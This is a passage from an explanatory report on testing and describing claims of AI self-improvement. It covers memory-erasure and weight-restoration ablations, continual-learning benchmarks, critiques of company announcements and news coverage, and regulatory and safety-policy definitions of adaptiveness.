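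| 4. Restore the release-day weights or harness | The gain does not need the change to that part | The gain depends on the change to that part |
| 5. Use held-out tasks, near and far | What the system gained carries over to new tasks | It gained specific answers or a narrow procedure |
| 6. Match the computing cost | The system does more with the same resources | It used more text, time or attempts |
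| 7. Repeat the runs and shuffle the task order | The gain is stable | Luck or a favourable order produced it |

### Erasing and replacing the notes

Testers can erase a system's whole memory store to see whether the system needs it, or erase a single item to see what that item does. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports on agents that kept memory files during 30 hours in a world with blocks and a rock. One test was to build as many towers as possible, starting with only enough blocks for two. Almost all the agents had discovered that throwing the rock hard enough produced more blocks. When the researchers deleted every mention of this technique from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on three other goals did not change. This ties that text to one skill, although with five runs per goal, the test could have missed small effects on the other goals.

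A tester has to find every copy of the information in the notes, because the conversation history or saved files may also contain it. If only 20 of 200 tasks match a stored note, a 30-point gain on those 20 raises the total score by just 3 points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends basing the main comparison on tasks for which the store could have returned something relevant. It also recommends testing a version that gets the raw records of earlier tasks, to find out whether turning them into lessons helps.

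An empty store also shortens the context, which can itself change a model's behaviour. Irrelevant notes of the same length control for this. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) tested agents that save notes to files when their context fills up. The researchers copied each run at that point and continued it with the agent's own notes, blank files, or notes from a different task. Average success was 14.1 points lower with blank files and 11.5 points lower with notes from a different task than with the agent's own notes, so most of the benefit depended on having the right notes.

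*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reported a different result for models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Swapping a stored memory for one with a different fact changed the outcome in 14.2% of cases. But swapping it for another memory with the same fact changed the outcome in 13.1%, and making a tiny numerical change to it changed the outcome in 11.9%. Almost any disturbance of the memory affected some outcomes, so the experiment did not establish that the robots used the facts.

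### Blocking the web and restoring old parts

A lower score without web access shows that the system needs online material, but the system may not have become better at finding that material. To check this, a tester can give the system's release-day version access to today's web. If that version scores as high as the current one, the gain came from changes in the web rather than in the system. The system's stored notes can contain text copied from web pages, so the tester should also try blocking the web and erasing the notes at the same time.

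Restoring old weights takes more work than clearing a database, and usually only the developer can do it. If the score drops when the release-day weights run in the current harness, the gain depends on the new weights. As with MetaClaw, the drop doesn't show whether the model gained an ability or only got better at using its notes, so the tester should also run the current weights with the release-day store and harness.

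### New tasks, equal computing and repeated runs

Held-out tasks can be more or less similar to the earlier ones. Suppose a coding assistant has learned to fix a date error in one program. A near test is a different date error in the same program. A farther test is a unit-conversion error in a different program written in another language, where the same way of tracing the fault should work. If the assistant passes only the near test, that suggests it learned a narrow lesson. The test set must leave out tasks that are almost identical to old ones, since an agent could solve these by reusing an old answer.

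Yang, Yin and Wu (2026), in *Discovery Foundation Models*, propose comparing a store of lessons with stores that contain only facts, complete records of past tasks, or successful past solutions. If the past solutions work just as well, the lessons may be adding nothing. They also want tests to include tasks where a lesson should not be applied, because a system that uses every lesson everywhere can do well on a test that contains only tasks where the lessons apply.

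The amount of computation matters because a system with memory often reads more text or makes more attempts, and extra attempts alone can raise a score, as pass@*k* shows. The simplest remedy is to give both versions the same limits on text, time and attempts. If that is impossible, the tester can report scores at several levels of computation.

Repeated runs should use different task orders, since the agents in the Salesforce tests did better with memory in the default order and worse with it in random orders. The tester should also vary which version runs first. In the experiments behind *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*, the version with memory ran first in all eight pairs, and the computing service became about 3.5 times slower over several days. The version without memory gave up on 20 tasks, while the version with memory gave up on one. Because the order was fixed, the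 researchers could not tell whether memory or the slowdown caused the difference.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company claims that its support agent has taught itself to solve customers' problems. A tester gives it 200 held-out tasks:

| Condition | Solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Release-day system | 80 | 40% |
| Current system | 124 | 62% |
| Current system, store erased | 82 | 41% |
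| Current system, irrelevant notes | 92 | 46% |

Another set of 200 tasks would give slightly different scores. For a score *p* on *n* tasks, the standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For the current system, this is √(0.62 × 0.38/200), or about 3.4 percentage points. To compare two scores, the tester squares their standard errors, adds them and takes the square root, which gives about 4.9 points here. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 10 points on each side:

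| Comparison | Difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Current system minus release-day system | 22 points | 12 to 32 |
| Current system minus the same with the store erased | 21 points | 11 to 31 |
| Relevant notes minus irrelevant notes | 16 points | 6 to 26 |
| Irrelevant notes minus erased store | 5 points | −5 to 15 |
| Current system with the store erased minus release-day system | 1 point | −9 to 11 |

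The first three ranges are entirely above zero, so the whole system has improved on tasks like these, it needs its store to perform at this level, and the content of the notes matters. The gain is mainly in assisted performance.

The 5-point difference could be chance, so it doesn't show that irrelevant notes help. The test also doesn't prove that the model stayed the same. With the store erased, the current system scored just 1 point above the release-day system, but the range allows for a gain of up to 11 points from new weights or a new harness. Records showing that the weights were frozen would rule out new weights without any statistics, but they wouldn't rule out a new harness.

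The tester can narrow the range by comparing the results task by task. Suppose the current system without its store solves 10 tasks that the release-day system fails, and fails 8 that the release-day system solves. The 95% margin is then

1.96 × √(10 + 8 − (10 − 8)²/200)/200

or about 4 points, so the range shrinks to between −3 and 5.

All these ranges apply to one set of notes. Suppose the company has five fresh copies of the agent build notes on the same earlier tasks, each in a different random order, and they score 62%, 55%, 58%, 49% and 60%. The average is about 57%, with a 95% margin of about 6 points. If the company had published only the first run, it would have overstated the gain by about 5 points.

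### Accurate recall and better behaviour

Many memory tests give an agent a long history and then ask questions about it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* argues that a high score on such a test is not evidence of learning. Four things have to go right before a stored experience improves what an agent does:

1. The store still contains the record.
2. The harness finds it and puts it into the context.
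3. The model uses it when deciding what to do.
4. The decision turns out better than it would have been without the record.

A question about the past mainly tests the first two steps. If each of the four steps worked 90% of the time when the earlier ones had worked, the record would be available after the second step in 81% of cases but would improve the result in only 66%.

For example, a shop might shorten its return period from 30 days to 14. A support agent could correctly state the old rule, the new rule and the date of the change, but still accept a return made 25 days after purchase. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* cites evidence that models can state that a fact has changed without using the change in their final answers.

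One proposal is to test retention, adaptation and transfer separately. Retention means that a gain survives time and later experience. If a lesson raises an agent's score by 20 points and only 5 of those points remain a month later, the agent has retained a quarter of the gain. Adaptation means adjusting to a valid change without damaging other skills, and a tester can measure it by how long the agent keeps making the old error. Transfer means that the experience helps with new tasks. To measure all three, the tester has to run the same tests before the agent learns something, immediately afterwards and again after later updates. A single test at the end can't show when a gain appeared or whether it lasted.

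### Benchmarks for learning from experience

Some newer benchmarks measure behaviour over a series of tasks. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, set three requirements for such tasks:

- The system must start well below the highest possible score, and general training must not be enough to close the gap.
- The tasks must share some hidden structure that the system can discover.
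- Earlier tasks must provide feedback that helps with later ones.

In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure column names. Prices are in cents for electronics and dollars for other products. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and gets a higher reward for using fewer, so it benefits from remembering how the database works. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

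They run the same system with and without its experience on each question, then calculate

normalised gain = (score with experience − score without)/(highest possible score − score without)

In the invented support example, this would be (62 − 41)/(100 − 41), or about 36%. The highest gain that Asawa, Glaze and colleagues measured was 25.4%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the complete history in its context. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. Agentic Context Engineering, the method with a revisable playbook, gained 8.6% and cost more than any other system. Dedicated memory systems did worse than keeping the history, at least while the history fitted into the context.

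*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 series of five professional assignments, or levels, and an agent must pass each level to unlock the next. It counts a change to the weights or stored state as learning, but stresses that keeping state does not prove an agent has become more capable. With frozen weights, the best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of levels and finished 23.3% of the series.

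Neither figure measures learning directly. One failure locks all the later levels, so a system with a constant 75% chance of passing each level it reached would have similar results. A strong model might also pass many levels without using its earlier experience. To find out how much that experience contributed, a tester would have to erase the stored state between levels.

### Continual AutoResearch

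Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) used such a reset in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* to test whether research agents learn from one project to the next. They tested five agents: Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5 in Claude Code, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6-Sol in Codex, and Kimi K3 in OpenCode. None of the models' weights changed.

The tasks were small machine-learning projects, such as predicting electricity demand, classifying data in a table, or finding a formula that fits a set of measurements. They came in nine series of three to five related tasks. In the persistent condition, the agent continued the same session from task to task, keeping its conversation, code and results. In the reset condition, it started each task with a new session and an empty folder. The comparison covered 32 tasks per agent, excluding the first task in each series because the agent had no earlier experience to use.

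Agents usually had 30 minutes per task and could submit several solutions. The researchers scored these on hidden data after the run and converted the scores to a common scale from 0 to 100. They also gave the datasets neutral names to keep models from recognising a well-known dataset and applying a solution from their training.

Their main measure rewards both good and early solutions. If *B* is the time budget and best(*t*) is the highest score reached by time *t*, it is

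(1/*B*) ∫ best(*t*) d*t*, from 0 to *B*

best(*t*) is 0 until the first valid solution. An agent that submits an 80-point solution after 6 of its 30 minutes and never improves on it gets 64 points. If it submits the same solution after 15 minutes, it gets 40.

All five agents did better on this measure with persistent sessions, by between 3.0 points (GPT-5.4) and 21.3 points (Kimi K3). But their lead shrank as time went on. The table shows the best score so far in the persistent condition minus the best score so far in the reset condition:

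| Share of the time used | Average | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6-Sol | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | +24.0 | +44.6 | +26.7 | +18.3 | +11.4 | +18.9 |
| Half | +15.7 | +26.1 | +21.3 | +19.8 | +9.5 | +1.6 |
| Three quarters | +6.5 | +13.2 | +24.6 | −2.8 | +3.5 | −6.2 |
| All | +1.2 | +1.7 | +6.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −0.5 |

Much of the early lead came from submitting a valid solution sooner. Kimi K3 took an average of 9.5 minutes to reach its first valid solution in a persistent session and 18.7 minutes after a reset. After a reset, all five agents took longer on average than 7.5 minutes, a quarter of the usual budget, so many of their scores at that point were still zero. When Qin and colleagues measured time from each run's first valid solution, only Sonnet 4.6 kept a large advantage (6.6 points). When they also subtracted the quality of the first solution, no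 agent had an advantage. Experience gave the agents a head start but did not make them better at improving a solution.

Without Sonnet 4.6, the average lead at the end would have been slightly negative. Sonnet's final chosen solutions were 7.6 points better with persistence, but about 60% of that came from the four formula-finding tasks, where it gained 41.2 points. Its median gain across all tasks was 1.3 points.

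The evidence from repeated runs is also thin. The researchers repeated the comparison three times for GPT-5.6-Sol and used a single pair of runs for everything else. In the repeats, the gain on the main measure varied by up to 7.1 points, more than the gain they report for GPT-5.6-Sol (6.1) or GPT-5.4 (3.0). The larger results for Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6 are more convincing.

A persistent session contains code and conversation as well as lessons. To test the lessons alone, Qin and colleagues started a new session for every task and passed on only "insight cards", on which the agent had summarised its earlier experiments, the evidence and the conditions under which each lesson applied. Some runs got cards from the same series, some got cards from an unrelated one, and some got none. This experiment covered four agents and four tasks about energy data:

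| Agent | First solution, relevant minus unrelated cards | Final solution, relevant minus unrelated cards | Final solution, relevant minus no cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | +2.6 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +3.9 | −3.2 | +0.3 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −2.9 | −0.2 | +14.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | +5.9 | +0.2 | +5.0 |

Sonnet 4.6's and GPT-5.4's final scores were 14.9 and 4.8 points higher with unrelated cards than with no cards, and the gains with relevant cards were almost the same. Having any cards at all may have helped, or the runs without cards may have been unlucky. The unrelated cards may also have contained useful advice, since in one documented case they came from other forecasting projects. Four tasks are too few to distinguish these explanations.

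In the logs, relevant cards helped with one task and hurt with another. In a solar power task, the cards suggested looking for a repeating daily pattern. The agent checked the new data, found that the pattern had a different length and adjusted its model. Its first solution had an error of 0.54, compared with 1.41 with unrelated cards. In the other task, the cards described almost the same dataset and recommended one type of model. Sonnet 4.6 had a working solution after 9.2 minutes instead of 21.4, but it never explored other types. Its final error was 0.588, compared with 0.543 with unrelated cards and 0.538 in the reset condition.

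### Testing unseen combinations

Xu and colleagues propose a test for their claim that stored notes cannot replace training when a task requires a new combination of known concepts. An agent works in a field for several sessions and meets each concept only separately. It then gets tasks that combine two or more of those concepts. For example, a coding assistant might use one library for maps and another for payments in separate projects, then have to build a delivery service with both.

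The test compares four versions of the same model. One retrieves records of past cases, one retrieves written rules, one trains on its experience, and one combines retrieval with training. All four get the same number of examples and the same resources for training, answering and storage. Researchers measure each version's performance twice, once normally and once without the records or rules it acquired.

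Better performance by the trained version, even without its notes, would support Xu and colleagues. They accept that their claim about performance would be false for any field in which a frozen model with notes consistently matched a system that can update itself. The result could differ between fields, for example if models already know how software libraries fit together but not how new drugs interact.

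However, the proposed test shows the learner no combinations, whereas the theorem assumes it sees examples of some and has to predict the others. Knowing what two drugs do separately may not reveal how they interact, in which case neither notes nor training would help. Showing the learner some combinations and holding out the rest would match the theorem better.

*EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) uses a similar design for agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings. An agent practises two basic tasks, then attempts a harder one that builds on both. The benchmark compares the result with an attempt at the harder task without practice. It does not include the full set of versions and equal budgets that Xu and colleagues ask for.

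### What the tests miss

Removing one part at a time can give misleading results when the parts depend on each other. In another invented example, a vendor changes both the weights and the harness:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 40% | 43% |
| New weights | 42% | 62% |

Restoring the old weights lowers the score by 19 points, and restoring the old harness lowers it by 20. These drops add up to 39 points, although the whole gain is only 22. The new weights alone add 2 points and the new harness alone adds 3. The other 17 appear only when both are present, so it makes no sense to ask what share of the gain belongs to the weights.

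If an agent has a lesson in both its notes and its weights, erasing only one copy may not lower its score. A tester who erases only one copy at a time would then wrongly conclude that neither matters.

Testing every combination of parts would solve both problems, but five parts have 32 combinations, and five runs of each would take 160 evaluations. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore warns that the result of removing a part applies only to the configuration tested. *SCLATE* (2026) compared ten models with various harnesses and memory systems and found that models differ widely in how they use the same harness and memory. A memory system that helps one model may therefore do little for another. Yang, Yin and Wu recommend testing a change both on its own and in the complete system. A stricter checker, for instance, may catch more errors but also stop an agent from exploring useful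 ideas.

The tests also can't show who caused an improvement, because a note has the same effect whether the agent or an employee wrote it. To find out whether the system improved itself, an investigator needs records of who proposed, judged and approved each change.

### Checks for someone who sees only the product

A user can't inspect the store or restore old weights, but can run rough versions of some of the tests. The first step is to write a set of tasks with answers that are easy to check, keep it private, and run it in a new conversation each time. With 40 tasks and scores near 50%, the difference between two scores has a 95% margin of error of about 22 points, so only large changes will stand out. A task-by-task comparison can detect somewhat smaller ones.

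1. *Turn memory off.* If the gain disappears, it probably depended on stored notes or past conversations. If it remains, the user should check for project files and custom instructions, which the memory setting may not affect.
2. *Turn search off.* If the assistant can no longer answer questions about recent events, it was probably looking them up. If it still can, the information may come from newer weights, a note or text that the vendor adds to every conversation.
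3. *Use a new account.* A gain that exists only in the old account is probably personal memory. A gain that also appears in the new account must come from something that users share, such as the model, the harness or the web.
4. *Check the model version.* If the name or date of the model has changed, the vendor may have replaced it with a successor. Where the vendor still offers the old version, the user can run the same tasks on both. If the version is the same and the gain remains in a new account with memory and search off, the vendor has probably changed the harness or updated the weights without changing the name, and a user can't tell which.

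## How announcements, news reports and laws describe self-improvement

Most people who hear that an AI system improves itself will never test the claim, so they rely on the company's announcement or a news report. These often leave out which part of the system changed.

### Claims and evidence

In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that the company had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". He called the improvement slow but "undeniable". He did not name a system, explain what had changed or give any data.

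Other companies have been more specific. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, describes M2.7 as its first model to participate deeply in its own evolution. OpenAI said in February 2026 that its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex had been "instrumental in creating itself", as quoted in Zero Shot Press' *The Recursive Loop*. IBM says an agent that uses its ALTK-Evolve software "learns on the job". Cognizant's *Self-Improving Agent Networks Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a group of agents became nearly 40 times better at a business game. The table includes two more products: ChatGPT's memory, which OpenAI extended to all of a user's past conversations in April 2025, and Composer, which Cursor retrains frequently.

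| Claim | What changed | Evidence offered | Missing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: AI systems are "improving themselves" | Not stated | None | Any test of a named system |
| MiniMax: "self-evolution" | A harness that M2.7 edited. M2.7 also helped staff with training experiments | A 30% gain on internal tests | A test on separate tasks by an outsider |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.3-Codex helped create itself | Staff developed the finished model with help from early versions | Examples of the work and the team's impressions | The same development work without the model's help |
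| OpenAI: ChatGPT remembers past conversations | The text that the harness adds to the context | A description of the feature | The same tasks with memory on and off |
| IBM: an agent "learns on the job" | A store of guidelines | A rise from 50.0% to 58.9% on new tasks | Repeated runs and irrelevant guidelines |
| Cognizant: agents improved nearly 40-fold | Files with strategies and plans | One series of seven games | More series, erased files and other parks |
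| Cursor: Composer improves from real use | The weights | A comparison on live users | An outside test on held-out tasks |

Some companies state clearly which parts of their systems stay the same. Cognizant repeats throughout its announcement that the models' weights never changed. *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (2026), by Microsoft researchers, uses the phrase "test-time learning" for a system that builds up a library of knowledge, but specifies in its first sentence that the system works without parameter updates. IBM explains that its software retrieves guidance and puts it into the prompt. Readers can tell from these descriptions which part of the system to test.

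### Cognizant's amusement park

In the game Mini Amusement Parks, an agent runs a simulated park for 100 days and makes one decision a day, such as building a ride, hiring a janitor or paying for research that unlocks better rides. Cognizant's system uses a coordinator and six specialist agents, all based on language models, while ordinary code checks what each decision costs and whether the rules allow it. The agents keep no memory between turns, so anything they need later has to go into text files. These files start with the game's economic data and some rules written by people.

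The system improves the files in five steps:

1. *Plan.* Before a game, a separate group of agents, the planner, compares the best game so far with the latest one. It writes a plan and proposes up to three new strategies.
2. *Play.* The playing agents reread the plan on every turn.
3. *Watch.* Every ten days, another agent suggests small corrections and can end a game that is going badly.
4. *Judge.* After the game, the planner uses the log to decide whether each strategy met its success condition. It adds confirmed strategies to the rules and drops the ones that failed.
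5. *Keep the best.* The plan from the highest-scoring game becomes the starting point for the next one.

The score rose from 12,121 in the first game to 331,642 in the fifth, fell to 195,812 in the sixth and reached 483,019 in the seventh. Cognizant used the same models, prompts and code throughout, and nobody intervened between games. In the notation of the first section, only *M* changed, so new weights cannot explain the gain.

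The figure of 40 depends heavily on the low first score. *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)* (Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the game, reports an average human score of 2,062,681 at the difficulty Cognizant used. If the two scales are the same, Cognizant's system started at about 0.6% of that score and ended at about 23%. A simple GPT-5 agent with the game's manual and no notes averaged 7.16% of the human score, about 148,000. The score in Cognizant's best game is about 3.3 times as high, which is still a large difference.

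Scores also vary a lot without any learning. GPT-5 averaged 7.16% with a spread of 8.36 percentage points, so a game one spread above average would score about 15.5%, close to the 16% in Cognizant's fifth game. Part of this spread comes from differences between parks. The game's randomness seems to matter less, because Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues got fairly similar final values when they repeated the same actions.

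Choosing the best game as the new starting point can make luck look like progress. Suppose five plans are equally good, and each scores 200,000 on average with a standard deviation of 100,000. The best of five games will score about 316,000 on average, but the winning plan will still average 200,000 when repeated. Cognizant's drop from 331,642 to 195,812 fits this pattern, although Cognizant attributes it to experiments with new strategies. A score of 483,019 would be very unusual with these invented numbers, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the whole series.

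There is also reason to think the judging step helps. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues let five models practise for 100 days and write notes for themselves. At the same difficulty, GPT-5's score rose from 7.16% to 10.21% and Grok 4's from 0.62% to 1.24%, while the other three did worse. In many of the notes, the models repeated the manual or credited their latest action with an effect of the park's overall design. Checking strategies against a log could catch some of these mistakes. But Cognizant's planner judges up to three new strategies in the same game, so it may credit one with another's result.

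The experiment therefore supports the claim that, with fixed models, the system probably got better at this game by revising its files. It doesn't show how large the improvement was or whether it would carry over to another park. A rule about when to pay for research might carry over more easily than a plan built around one park's lakes and paths.

Cognizant reports first place on the game's leaderboard for AI systems, but this doesn't show how well its system would do in other parks. The standard evaluation uses three games in each of three parks that were not available for practice. Cognizant reports a single series and no results for a second park. Its system had also played six full games before its best one, while the published GPT-5 agent had only the manual. Playing nine games with the original files and nine with the final files, spread over those three parks, would give a much better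 estimate of any improvement.

### IBM's five scenarios

IBM tested its guidelines on AppWorld, which groups its tasks into scenarios. Each scenario usually has three versions of a similar request, and an agent gets credit only if it completes all of them. Agent Toolkit's *Results*, part of the software's documentation, lists these scores:

| Difficulty | Without guidelines | With guidelines |
|---|---|---|
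| Easy | 79.0% | 84.2% |
| Medium | 56.2% | 62.5% |
| Hard | 19.1% | 33.3% |
| All | 50.0% | 58.9% |

IBM describes the improvement as "true generalization rather than memorization". The test tasks were new to the agent, which is good evidence against simple copying. But the percentages fit a test with only 56 scenarios, where the agent completed 33 with guidelines and 28 without. The large gain on hard scenarios would be a change from 4 to 7 out of 21. Even if the agent gained five scenarios overall and lost none, a sign test would give a p-value of about 0.06.

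The full study, *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026), tested several ways of writing and choosing guidelines, all with GPT-4.1. The best raised the scenario score to 64.3%. Another, which used guidelines from only the three most similar earlier tasks, lowered it to 48.2%. The study's statement that every configuration beat the baseline leaves out this result.

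The share of individual tasks completed rose much less in the best configuration, from 69.6% to 73.2%. The guidelines seem to have helped mainly by making the agent more consistent across versions of the same scenario. This greater reliability is useful to a customer, but it is not clear evidence of a new ability.

AppWorld also suits this kind of memory. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* points out that its related tasks and recurring interfaces make earlier experience easy to reuse. For example, a note about logging in to a music app may help with a different request in the same app. The result is weaker evidence of how the agent would perform with software it has never seen.

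Finally, the experiment did not test learning on the job. IBM generated the guidelines from one earlier run on practice tasks, then used them on the test tasks. An agent that learned "one task at a time", as IBM puts it, would add guidelines after each test task, and its score should rise over the course of the test.

### How claims grow in the news

MiniMax's announcement covers two kinds of work. In the first, an internal version of M2.7 built a harness that helps researchers run training experiments by searching the literature, starting experiments, reading logs and fixing code. People make the important decisions. MiniMax estimates that M2.7 can handle 30% to 50% of this workflow.

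In the second, M2.7 worked without human help for more than 100 rounds. It studied failed attempts, changed a harness's code, ran tests and decided whether to keep each change. It found better settings for how randomly the model picks its words, wrote more specific instructions and added a check for endless loops. MiniMax reports a 30% gain in "a model's programming performance" but doesn't specify which model. These changes improved a harness and its settings, whereas the research assistance may have contributed to new weights.

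News reports differed in how they described M2.7's self-evolution. CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (2026) kept the qualification that M2.7 does 30% to 50% of the work only in certain research scenarios. VentureBeat's *New MiniMax M2.7 proprietary AI model is self-evolving* said the model's defining characteristic is its role in its own creation. DataNorth's *MiniMax releases M2.7* made the strongest claim, that the self-evolution loop runs in the deployed model. A customer could conclude that their copy of M2.7 keeps improving as they use it, which MiniMax does not claim.

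News coverage also changed Zuckerberg's statement. Live Science's *Meta AI takes first step to superintelligence* reported that Meta's researchers had seen systems improve "without human input", but Zuckerberg's letter does not include that condition. The difference matters because a system that engineers improve with AI's help is far less remarkable than one that needs no engineers.

Futurism noted that Zuckerberg had given no details. But it cited Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023, as an example of recursive self-improvement and described it as a bot that continuously rewrites its own code. In fact, Voyager only adds to its store of game programs, and GPT-4, the model that writes them, stays the same.

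### Why the cases are easy to confuse

Everyday words such as "memory" and "learn" are part of the problem. Unlike a person's memory, a chatbot's "memory" is usually a file that someone can delete. Cognizant writes that language models "do not learn from experience" and also that its system did. Both statements can be true, because the first is about the models and the second is about the system around them.

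The term "the AI" is also often ambiguous. In TechCrunch's *RSI is the new AGI* (2026), an Anthropic programmer estimates that the tool Claude Code wrote close to 100% of his team's code, and the article concludes that Claude Code was "literally writing itself". But Claude Code is only the harness, so improving its code does not change Claude's weights. In OpenAI's claim about GPT-5.3-Codex, "itself" refers to both the finished model and its early versions. The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself* reports that OpenAI's team used those early versions to find bugs in training, manage deployment and evaluate test results.

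Companies have commercial reasons to describe self-improvement in different ways. A start-up that wants investment has a reason to make an ordinary engineering process sound like the beginning of superintelligence. A company that sells harnesses has a reason to stress that customers can improve an agent while the model's weights stay the same, because customers usually can't change the weights. Salesforce notes that most businesses leave the retraining of large models to the companies that provide them.

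Many readers also misunderstand what a chatbot does. In 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, asked about 2,300 American adults what an AI tool such as ChatGPT does when asked a question. Forty-five percent thought that it looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% thought that it follows a script of prewritten responses. Only 28% said that it predicts words from patterns it has learned.

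The first answer is less wrong than it used to be, because many chatbots now search the web before they respond. But someone who imagines a database will probably assume every improvement is a larger database, and may not expect training to change how the system handles new problems. The question did not cover whether people think a chatbot learns from their own conversations, which would be more relevant to memory features.

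Some systems, such as MetaClaw, both retrieve new information and gain new abilities, so clearer wording would not remove every difficulty. An accurate announcement about such a system has to describe each change separately.

### How "recursive self-improvement" widened

In the older idea of recursive self-improvement, the machine does the improving, either by designing better machines, as Good imagined, or by altering its own program, as Schmidhuber proposed. Eliezer Yudkowsky later used the term "seed AI" for a system that could improve its own intelligence, including by changing its own architecture.

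By 2026, many people were also using the phrase for research in which people work with AI tools. Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told TechCrunch that this differs from the classic definition, under which there are "no humans needed". Richard Socher, whose company Recursive Superintelligence has self-improvement as its goal, similarly requires that an AI system come up with research ideas, carry them out and check the results automatically.

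Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called self-improvement "a continuum" and said the industry had not yet reached what people usually mean by the term. Doris Xin, the founder of Disarray, argued that self-improvement would already be here if computing power and time were unlimited. Since nobody has unlimited computing power, her claim is compatible with Pichai's.

Ajeya Cotra of METR has proposed three milestones that make the disagreement more precise:

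- *Adequacy.* AI systems can continue doing research after all the people have left, even if the work is slower or less valuable.
- *Parity.* AI systems without people do research as well as people without AI.
- *Supremacy.* AI systems without people do better than people and AI working together.

Cotra wrote that she would not be "totally shocked" if the first milestone had already passed, and she expects it within a couple of years. She is less certain about parity, but thinks supremacy would follow within another year. All three milestones concern research by AI systems in general, so none requires a model to change its own weights.

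According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the phrase spread rapidly on social media after Anthropic reported how much Claude had raised its engineers' productivity. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) suggested that recursive self-improvement might already be under way, partly because developers have used AI to design AI for years. By that standard, it began long before today's chatbots. Der Spiegel (2026) described it more narrowly as AI that sets its own goals and improves its own ability to learn, and reported Anthropic's view that such systems did not exist yet.

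Salesforce uses "recursive self-improvement" even more loosely, to describe automated maintenance of business agents. Software finds what is failing, works out why, tries several fixes in simulation and keeps the combinations that work. A company may require a person to approve each step. This can be useful, but "recursive" originally meant that a system also gets better at improving itself, which Salesforce's version doesn't require of the agent.

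A rule's effect depends on which meaning of self-improvement it uses. A proposal quoted by Willison (2026) would slow recursive self-improvement by forbidding the laboratory with the top-ranked model from using that model to develop frontier AI. This would restrict AI-assisted research at one company but would not affect agents that revise their own notes or harnesses, including those that other companies build on the same model. A 2026 research workshop on self-improvement avoided some of this confusion by asking, as Turing Post reports, what changes, when and how.

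### Definitions in law and safety policy

Regulators faced a version of the problem before chatbots became popular. In a 2019 discussion paper on medical software, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguished *locked* from *adaptive* algorithms. A locked algorithm always gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same input can produce different results before and after the change.

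These definitions don't fit today's assistants well. Suppose a frozen model helps doctors interpret X-rays, and the harness saves a note about a case. The next day, the model gives a different answer for the same X-ray because the note is in its context. The product has adapted if the input is only the X-ray, but the model may still be locked if the input is everything it receives, including the note. A model that picks its words partly at random may also give two different answers for the same X-ray without having learned anything.

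The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Its introductory text describes adaptiveness as a self-learning capacity that lets the system change while in use. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission explained that "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so a frozen system still counts as AI. The Commission also wrote that an adapted system may give different results for the same inputs. The Act's definition covers the whole system and does not mention weights, so an information store that an agent fills by itself could plausibly count as adaptiveness. A note that an employee writes is a weaker case because the system did not learn it by itself.

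Both sets of rules let developers specify changes in advance. The FDA can approve a plan that describes future modifications and how the manufacturer will test them, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each one. Under the EU Act, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn do not count as a "substantial modification" if the provider specified them in advance and they were part of the first assessment. The Act also requires providers of such systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later decisions. A similar problem occurs when an agent saves a wrong answer and then treats it as an example.

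In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, OpenAI uses "AI self-improvement" to mean a model's ability to speed up AI research. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. The "Critical" level requires fully automated AI research. One sign of this would be a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

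The table applies the three definitions to four cases. The FDA column assumes that the product is a medical device and that the regulator looks at the whole product. The entries are interpretations, because none of the texts discusses these exact cases.

| Case | FDA: adaptive? | EU: adaptive after deployment? | OpenAI: self-improvement risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent saves notes that change its later answers | Probably | Probably | No |
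| A product changes its own weights during use | Yes | Yes | Not by itself |
| A vendor releases a retrained version | No, if it stays fixed between releases | Probably not | Only if AI greatly speeds up the research |
| A frozen model helps people train a successor | No | No | Yes, if the speed-up is large enough |

A company could therefore truthfully say that a model poses a high self-improvement risk, referring to its effect on research, and that the model never changes after release, referring to its weights.

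### When regulators challenge a claim

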